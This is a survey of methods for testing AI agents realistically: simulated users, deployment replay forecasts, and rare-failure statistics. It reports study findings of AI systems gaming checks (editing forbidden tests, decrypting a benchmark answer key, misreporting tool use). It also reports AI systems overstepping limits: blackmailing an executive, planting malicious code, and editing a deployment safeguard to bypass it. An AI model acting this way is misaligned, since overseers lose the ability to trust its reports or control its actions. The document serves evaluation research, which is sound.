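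The simulator is probably weakest when an agent misbehaves. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original transcript helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. This happens, for example, when the new model deletes a shared database that the old one left alone. The simulator also can't use read-only access to find out what the deletion would have returned, so it has to invent the response. The agent's first harmful step may rest on realistic information, but its later steps depend more on invented responses.

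A model can recognize a test that uses real tools if the request looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts as tests or real use. It classified every transcript from SWE-Bench, which uses real programming problems from GitHub, as a test, along with at least 98.9% of those from five other groups of tests. It labeled only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of real conversations whose last response OpenAI had regenerated. The model's reasoning often mentioned formats, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Real users rarely phrase requests that way, and testers can easily avoid such phrasing.

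### Simulated users

The auditor also has to play the user for the whole session. To test how well language models do this, two 2026 studies had people take over the customer role that a model normally plays in τ-bench, a customer service test for AI agents. Each task specifies what the customer should ask for, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares how 451 people and 31 language models wrote when they played the customer with the same agent across 165 airline and retail tasks. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

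| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, whereas people often waited for the agent to ask. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers were more likely to politely try another way. The researchers counted these behaviors partly by matching words, so individual figures are approximate.

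The agent failed 36.4% of tasks with people but 22.2% with the most favorable simulator, which therefore understated the failure rate by about two fifths. The agent did better with most general-purpose models simulating users than with people. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users, apparently because they followed the task's instructions poorly, and their failures could easily be mistaken for the agent's.

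Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users can understate or overstate an agent's success with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three for each possible success rate in five simulated runs (0%, 20%, and so on up to 100%), so the agent's average success with simulated users was 50%. Its average with people in the United States was 45.2%, but the differences were much larger for some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

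Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. The gap on the 60% tasks is harder to explain this way. Changing only the model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

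Simulated users represent some people worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between simulated and human results, measured at each difficulty level, was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated users would miss many failures that mainly affect AAVE speakers.

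Telling a simulator how people behave doesn't reliably make it more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used its own findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5-mini. Some habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and success rates with the simulator moved further from those with real people. The paper recommends testing broadly with simulators, then checking whether the conclusions hold when people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the people in both studies followed a script and had no flight or order of their own at stake.

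A simulated user in an audit may instead be too persistent. In Kissane and colleagues' five scenarios, if the target asks about the impossible test before changing it, the seed instructs the auditor to try different wordings to see whether any leads the target to cheat. A real developer who heard that a test was impossible would be more likely to look at the test. If the agent cheats only after several such attempts, the finding applies to users who keep pushing, and the agent's developer needs to know how many do.

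### What happens to failures when realism rises

If targets behave well because they recognize a test, more realistic tests should reveal more failures. The evidence supports this for only some models. In Kissane and colleagues' audits, using real prompts, tools and code did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. Cheating rose slightly for the older Sonnet 3.7, but the margins of error were wide. Greater realism could still have a larger effect, since the judge could identify most of the improved audits as tests.

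Critique refinement had a clearer effect. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, concerning behavior rose somewhat for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. In an earlier version of the experiment, the average score for concerning behavior rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4.7 it rose only from 0.14 to 0.16, within the margin of error.

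These changes don't show that suspicion had been restraining the Claude models. Refinement also made the audits longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the targets faced different temptations. For example, it removed the dramatic situations in which GPT-5.5 had tended to act drastically. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an experiment would have to change how real the situation seems while keeping the temptation the same.

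*Improving Evaluation Realism* reports that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar audited Gemini agents with Gram, a tool that resembles Petri. Making the environments more realistic and reducing nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage down to almost zero. An agent may sabotage less simply because it isn't being nudged, so the drop can't be attributed to realism alone.

Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* offers an explanation for such results. The researchers ran Gemini in three sets of scenarios. In the first, it has to do tasks that tempt it to falsify data, such as completing patient records before an audit. In the second, it must guess a number from unreliable hints but can find the file that contains the answer. In the third, it can blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. A language model then read Gemini's reasoning and recorded whether Gemini thought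 the situation was artificial and, if so, what it thought the situation was for.

Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly recognized that a scenario was artificial as it did overall. In those cases, it misbehaved less when it thought it was facing a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role in a simulation. In one blackmail run, it reasoned that the executive's affair, the strict deadline and the unreachable chief executive were "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail.

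This is a correlation, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have shown that the beliefs caused the behavior. The reasoning was also sometimes confused. In one run, Gemini's reasoning described the scenario as an ethics test and expressed delight at how clever the puzzle was, but Gemini falsified the data anyway. A model that so readily treats a scenario as a puzzle to solve might do the same in deployment if a real situation resembled one.

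*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes other experiments that disagree on whether awareness changes behavior. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced awareness had little causal effect on how open-weight models behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Coleman documented a case in which awareness instead led to worse behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't answer difficult research questions by honest searching, it worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice and tried another 16 times across 1,266 questions. An ordinary user's question has no answer key, so this exact failure can't happen in deployment, though the willingness to take a shortcut might carry over.

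### How an unrealistic test invents or hides failures

A simple formula shows why the effect of suspicion can go either way. Let a be the share of runs in which the target suspects a test, f_s its failure rate in those runs, and f_u its failure rate in the others:

**measured failure rate = a · f_s + (1 − a) · f_u**

In ordinary use, models seldom seem to suspect a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment in only 0.018% of the real conversations that Williams and colleagues examined. If that also holds for the situation in the audit, the failure rate in deployment will be close to f_u, and the audit's error is:

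**error = a · (f_s − f_u)**

Suppose the target fails in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, but it suspects one in half of the audit runs. If suspicion makes it careful and it fails in only 2% of those runs, the audit's overall failure rate is 6%, which is too low. If it instead treats the audit as a game and fails in 30% of them, the overall rate is 20%, which is too high. A target that reacts in both ways could produce the right rate by accident. So a failure rate from an unrealistic test is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in deployment.

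An unrealistic environment can also produce misleading results without making the target suspicious. A false error message can push the agent into a workaround it would never have needed, creating a failure that the test itself caused. A simulated customer who supplies every detail hides the failures that vague customers would cause. Making a test more realistic can also hide failures if the target no longer notices the planted opportunity, as happened in Anthropic's revised Petri audits.

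Counting only the runs in which the target voiced no suspicion, the remedy implied by the formula, may not be enough, because some of those targets may have been suspicious without mentioning it. These runs may also contain milder scenarios, since extreme ones are more likely to raise suspicion, so the result would describe a different set of situations.

The GPT-6 Astra study shows how hard it can be to interpret suspicion even when the model's reasoning is visible. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues put the model in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. They based the exercises on real incidents in which models attacked outside software projects during such exercises. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off. GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with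 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its attacks by pointing out that the environment was simulated, and it seems to have done so more often than the older models. Suspicion may therefore explain part of the increase. But the simulation may have been more an excuse for the attacks than the reason for them, because the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the flaws it cited also didn't exist. In one run, it dismissed a hash as fake because it had 63 characters, when the hash had the correct 64.

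Changing the instructions gave a clearer answer than reading the model's reasoning. The original exercise listed which networks the model could attack but didn't say everything else was forbidden. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks and added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe behavior fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the failures in those scenarios therefore depended on an instruction the model could read too broadly, and real users often give instructions like that. In the four runs where the behavior still occurred, the model broke an explicit prohibition, whether or not it believed the targets were real.

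## Replaying real deployment conversations

In all of these tests, an auditor or a researcher invents at least part of the situation. A developer with records of real use can take situations from them instead and have a new model respond. OpenAI published a method for this in June 2026, which Williams and colleagues call *deployment simulation*. It is mainly meant to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, but it can also help check whether a failure found by automated search could happen to real users.

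### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
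4. For each kind of misbehavior, fix the instructions of a grading model and count how many responses it flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked for a summary of a topic, received one, and then asked for three sources. The replay deletes the old model's list of sources, and the candidate model writes its own. If the candidate invents a source, we know the request was realistic because a real user made it. Only the continuation can be an artifact. This can happen if a simulated tool returns something false, if the replay runs the model under different settings from the product, or if the grader is wrong.

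OpenAI removes identifying details from the recorded conversations before replaying them, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this may cause the grader to wrongly flag the model for fabricating facts. The older model also wrote all the earlier responses, so the candidate may have to continue from a mistake it wouldn't have made.

Fixing the graders in advance stops a developer from adjusting the standard after seeing the results, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are accurate. If a grader mistakes one harmless answer in a thousand for a lie both before and after release, the predicted rate of lying will match the measured rate, but both will be too high.

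### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Their graders looked for 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the replay system and registered new ones on April 20, 2026. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

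The team compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts selected because earlier models responded to them badly. The other assumes each behavior will be as common as it was with the previous model.

When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. These cases cover only harmful content, because the challenging prompts don't test for the other behaviors. Across all 20 behaviors, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

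The gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one category, extremism. None of the four models gave a bad response to the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change three times. In real use, the rate of extremist content varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses, so one real weakness of the prompts counted as three misses. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 for replay and 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method got the direction right for seven of the nine kinds of harmful content when small changes are counted.

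A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, but can see which ones are forecast to. By the paper's rounded figures, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases that allow a comparison, and the direction was right in 10 of those 12.

The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

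That correlation is easy to achieve because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that no rate would change.

Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat the no-change assumption, and it failed this test. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If a grader flags K of N responses and the forecast rate is p:

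**loss = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N**

Replay had the lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Replay |
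| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Replay |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Replay |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No change |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The loss gives common behaviors more weight, so a few of them largely determined the result. Replay gained most from forecasting that lying about tools would triple, and lost most on fabricated facts. Excluding calculator hacking, replay's worst forecast proportionally, would have left replay only slightly behind the other method.

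Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change often gives a good estimate. But developers can't use that assumption to predict new problems. Replay gave the closer estimate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Replay therefore seems more useful for spotting large changes than for refining estimates of stable rates.

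### The calculator hacking error

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations recorded with GPT-5, their automated audit found it, so the method would have revealed the problem before release. Replay can therefore expose behavior that the recorded conversations don't contain. But calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the team knew of in this traffic, and it was relatively common, so the result provides little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer problems.

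Replay's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behavior. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have thought the problem was disappearing, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find out where such errors come from, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once they existed. This splits the error in two:

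**real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate in replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)**

The first factor is the *environment error*. Both sides of the comparison use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the replay conditions. The second is the *conversation-sample error*, which arises because people used GPT-5.4 somewhat differently from GPT-5.2. If the replay halves the rate of some behavior but the older conversations happen to double it, the two errors cancel out and the forecast is right by luck.

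The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The choice of conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, and the environment explains the remaining factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed responses with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since corrected this. Calculator hacking would be particularly sensitive to such a difference because it consists of misusing a tool. If the replay described the browser differently, or made the model less likely to use it, the behavior could mostly vanish. People presumably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked GPT-5.2 a few months earlier, so the older conversations were still a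 good sample.

A developer can look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. If the model lies about tools in 20 of every 100,000 real responses but only 5 of every 100,000 replayed ones, the forecast for the next model is probably too low. Multiplying that forecast by four would be a crude correction, since the new model may react differently to whatever is wrong with the replay. OpenAI ran this check for the GPT-5.5 system card and warned that its estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

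The age of the conversations also matters. The rate of many behaviors varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Whether the target can tell

A replayed conversation should give a model little reason to suspect a test, since a real user wrote the request. GPT-5.2 rarely classified real or replayed chats as tests, but it almost always recognized traditional evaluations. Williams and colleagues also looked in the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, including *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the response.

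| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

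This was a favorable case for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. When a new model continues an old model's conversations, the earlier responses may not sound like its own. Most of these chats also needed much less simulation than a coding session does.

Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with a language model simulating the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%.

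A mixture of models produced those sessions, so some of the gap may come from differences between models rather than from the replay. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which a GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook the replay for the real session in 42.6% of pairs. But this measures what Sol can detect, and Astra voiced suspicion more than three times as often as Sol on the same tasks. Using the same models for the replays as for the original sessions would make the comparison fairer.

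The suspicion makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a 53% reduction. The reduction was about 57% among tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

Because the monitor flagged so few sessions, its mistakes also matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless session in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false alarms in 54,218 sessions.

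OpenAI has not shown that replay forecasts work as well for coding agents as for chat. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, which suggests that the environment error was small. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but the paper doesn't compare them with its actual behavior.

### Checking a failure found by search

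Replay looks for failures in common situations, while an automated search may find a failure in a situation that never occurs in deployment. A developer can combine the two methods by looking through deployment records for situations like the one the search found and running the target in them.

Take the coding agent that edits a test after the user has told it not to. The developer could proceed as follows:

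1. Describe the situation without the failure, for example "the user has forbidden changes to the tests, and a test still fails after the agent's fix".
2. Search the recorded sessions for matches, and read a sample to make sure they really match.
3. Cut each matching session just after the test fails, and let the target continue several times.
4. Have a judge decide whether the target edited the test, and have people check the verdicts.

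The first two steps estimate p(x), the share of sessions in which the situation arises, and the last two estimate P(failure | x), the chance that the target fails in that situation. Suppose 200 of a million sessions match, and the target edits the test in 150 of 1,000 continuations. The deployment failure rate is then 0.0002 × 0.15, or 30 per million sessions. If the search missed half the matching sessions, the true rate is closer to 60 per million.

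The description in step 1 must not mention the edit. If the developer selected sessions in which an older agent had edited the test, the sample would consist of the most tempting cases, and the estimated failure rate would be too high.

Step 3 differs from OpenAI's procedure, which cuts conversations only after a user's message. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the user writes again, so the prohibition can come long before the test fails. A target that starts from the user's message may fix the bug properly and never encounter the failing test. Starting there is useful for estimating how often the failure would happen overall, but it leaves few cases in which to study the failure itself. Cutting later, much as Lim and Neo's continuation audits took over sessions midway, guarantees that the target encounters the failing test, but the target then has to work with code that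 another agent changed.

If the target edited the test in 90% of audits but only 15% of replays, most of the audit failures probably depended on something specific to the audit, such as a user who kept insisting. If the target never edits the test in replays, the developer can add the audit's other elements to the real sessions one at a time to see which one causes the edits.

A replay can sometimes confirm a class of failures without a targeted search. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI grouped the flagged coding sessions by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in several groups, including one where the agent ignored a user's limits on what code it could change. The forbidden test edit is a failure of this kind, so real requests can lead to a similar failure even if the exact scenario is rare.

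The GPT-6 Astra replays include another failure that would look staged in an audit. An employee asked for an emergency change and told the agent to deploy it directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so the agent edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy. The request and the project were real, and nobody had planted the safeguard as a temptation. This case is more debatable as a failure because the employee had asked for the deployment, though not for a change to the safeguard. A reviewer could reasonably think the agent should have asked first.

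### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use this method on private records, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat collection could take their place. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehavior. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

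*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, when GPT-5.1 continued these conversations, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use.

The substitute works much less well for agent-related behavior. For six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A few behaviors with almost no recorded cases could inflate that figure, but the weakness makes sense because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works for a long time. Testing coding agents would require public coding sessions instead, and nobody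 has yet shown that replaying them predicts real failure rates.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and a grader may need it to tell a lie from a mistake. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it worsened results most for concealed uncertainty.

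Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri. A GPT-5.4 judge looked for any misaligned behavior in responses from 15 models by four companies, 11 of which also had published Petri scores. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. This doesn't establish that Petri's invented scenarios measure something real. They point out that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, rather than the rare and serious failures it is designed to find. Newer models also tend to do better on both measures, which would produce some agreement anyway. Agreement about rankings also doesn't show that any particular Petri failure could occur in deployment.

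All of these results come from OpenAI, and no outside group seems to have published a replication. Outsiders could repeat the WildChat replays, but they couldn't compare them with what happened in real use. They also can't check the forecasts that OpenAI now publishes when it releases a model. For GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of responses would break its harassment policy without its other safeguards.

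### What replay leaves out

The main study used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, coding sessions, conversations with attached files, and any use through other companies' software. People may well use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and a failure that depends on an uploaded document can't appear in the sample. If a search finds such a failure and the developer finds no matching conversation, that may be because the sample excludes the conversations where it would occur.

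Replaying a single response also can't show how a user would react to it. Suppose a new model flatters users slightly more than the old one, and some of them gradually come to rely on it for every decision. Each replay starts from a conversation that the old model shaped, so this reliance never develops. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary, and simulated users can introduce their own artifacts.

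Past conversations are also a poor guide to new uses. Williams and colleagues tested their method on four similar models in one product over about seven months, and they warn against assuming that it would still work after a large change in model capabilities.

A lack of matches in past traffic doesn't rule out an attack either, because attackers choose the situation. The records contain attacks that people tried on earlier models, but attackers will adapt to the new one.

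Finally, replay will usually miss failures that are rare relative to the sample size. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

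## Finding the likeliest failures and estimating how often they occur

An automated search finds rare failures that random sampling from real traffic would seldom catch, but unlike sampling, it doesn't show how often they occur. Engineers who test aircraft and cars have long had the same problem, and AI researchers have borrowed several of their methods for combining search with sampling.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

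If an agent fails in a share r of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a convenient rule:

**no failures in N independent trials: r is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence**

A thousand trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Testers would need about 100,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of sessions. A product with ten million sessions a day would produce about 300 such failures in that time.

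The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge catches every failure. A thousand continuations of the same ten sessions provide much less evidence than a thousand different sessions. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

Discovering a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT responses, for which the rule gives a limit of 0.0004%. But they assumed their audit would detect a new misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only new misbehaviors more common than about 0.003%, a limit nearly seven times as high.

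Finding a failure by random testing can take more attempts than training the agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a tester would need more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than training took.

### Searching for the most probable failure

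*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision avoidance, where failures are so rare that random simulation reveals little, and later applied it to self-driving cars. The system runs in a simulator while a search program chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's slow response. If aₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the objective is:

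**maximize Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ), over sequences of disturbances that end in failure**

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures how probable the whole sequence is. Suppose a collision can result from either three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 10%, or one extreme gust with a probability of 0.001%. The three moderate gusts have a combined probability of 0.1%, which is 100 times higher, so the search ranks them above the extreme gust. An ordinary search for failures would rank the two equally.

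The search program usually uses reinforcement learning, so it learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward. It earns a large reward for causing a failure and a smaller one for coming close, and it loses reward for every improbable disturbance.

The probability of the most likely failure is only a lower limit on the overall failure rate, because thousands of less likely failure sequences could add up to much more.

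Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied the method to language models. They used models that had learned to continue text but had no further training as assistants. Each test starts with a harmless Reddit conversation. An attacker model adds some text, the target continues it, and the two take turns for three rounds. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores how unsafe the text is. The attacker's reward is:

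**α · (unsafety of the target's text) + ζ · (unsafety of both texts together) + γ · log p_target(attacker's text | conversation) / length**

The last term is the negative logarithm of perplexity under the target model. During training, the attacker writes two continuations at each turn and learns to prefer the one with the higher reward. The table compares the trained attacker with other sources of text, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

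| Source of the attacking text | Average log perplexity | Target's replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model trained on prompts that elicit toxic text | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people to provoke a chatbot | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untrained copy of the target | 3.07 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter was about five times as successful as the next best method, and its text was only slightly less probable. The weight γ controls the balance between success and probability. When Hardy and colleagues lowered γ, the attacker's text became less probable, even though attacks with probable text succeeded more often on average.

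Per-token averages make the attacks look more ordinary than they are. ASTPrompter's log perplexity is 0.6 higher than the untrained model's, so each token is on average a little over half as probable. This difference multiplies with each token, so a typical 20-token message would be e^(0.6 × 20), or about 160,000, times less probable. Dividing by length stops the attacker from earning reward just by writing less, but unlike the original objective, the resulting reward doesn't measure the probability of the whole sequence.

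### Probability under a language model

The larger problem is that p_target measures how likely the target is to write the attacker's text itself. That matters if the developer wants to know whether a model could drift into unsafe text on its own, but it doesn't measure how often a user would send such a message. In Hardy and colleagues' results, prompts written by people had a higher perplexity than text the model generated. Those people were trying to provoke a chatbot, so their prompts weren't typical, but they were possible.

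A language model also assigns probability to exact wordings, but a developer cares how likely a situation is, however the user words it. A user can forbid changes to the tests by writing "don't touch the tests", "leave the tests alone" or hundreds of other phrases. Each phrase has a low probability even if the instruction is common.

The probability also depends on where the conversation starts. "It's still failing" is a very probable message after a test has failed twice, but that probability doesn't measure how often users forbid test edits and then run into a test that keeps failing. A company could improve the estimate by fitting a model to its own recorded sessions, including how they begin, but it would still have to add up the probabilities of all the sessions that involve the same situation.

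### Correcting for a biased search

*Importance sampling* lets a tester look mostly where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. The tester draws situations from a proposal distribution q(x) instead of the deployment distribution p(x), and gives each result a weight of p(x)/q(x):

**estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · failure(xᵢ)**

Here failure(xᵢ) is 1 if the agent fails in trial i and 0 if it doesn't. A situation that the tester has made a thousand times as common as it is in real use counts for a thousandth as much.

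The coding agent from the replay example, with the same invented figures, shows how this works. In 200 of every million sessions, the user has forbidden changes to the tests and a test still fails after the agent's fix. The agent edits the test in 15% of those sessions, or 30 per million. If it also edits a forbidden test in 10 of every million other sessions, perhaps while tidying up, the true failure rate is 30 + 10 = 40 per million. The tester runs 1,000 trials, half in each group of sessions.

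| | Share of real sessions | Share of trials | Weight | Expected failures in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edit, test still failing | 0.02% | 50% | 0.0004 | 75 |
| All other sessions | 99.98% | 50% | about 2 | 0.005 |

The agent fails in about 7.5% of trials, nearly 2,000 times the true rate. Weighting the failures corrects this. The 75 failures, each weighted by 0.0004, contribute 75 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or 30 per million, to the estimated rate, which is exactly right for the first group.

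The second group shows the effect of a poor proposal. In 199 of 200 such experiments, its 500 trials contain no failure, and the estimate is about 30 per million, which is too low. In the remaining experiment, a single failure with a weight of 2 adds 2,000 per million, which makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The average over many experiments is correct, but a developer normally runs only one. If testers never try the second group, the estimate stays too low no matter how many trials they run.

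A wrong p(x) is harder to notice. If the first situation arises in 20 sessions per million instead of the assumed 200, its failures occur 3 times per million sessions, but the estimate is still 30. Running more trials makes the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving as well as the humanoids. A neural network predicted the chance of failure, f(x), from each starting condition. Because the final agents failed too seldom to learn from, the network learned mostly from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. The best proposal turns out to be:

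**q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)**

The square root matters because the same start can lead to different outcomes. A start that fails 1% of the time gets a tenth as many trials as an equally common start that always fails, instead of a hundredth, so the tester can still measure the first start's failure rate reasonably well.

| | Simulated driving | Humanoid |
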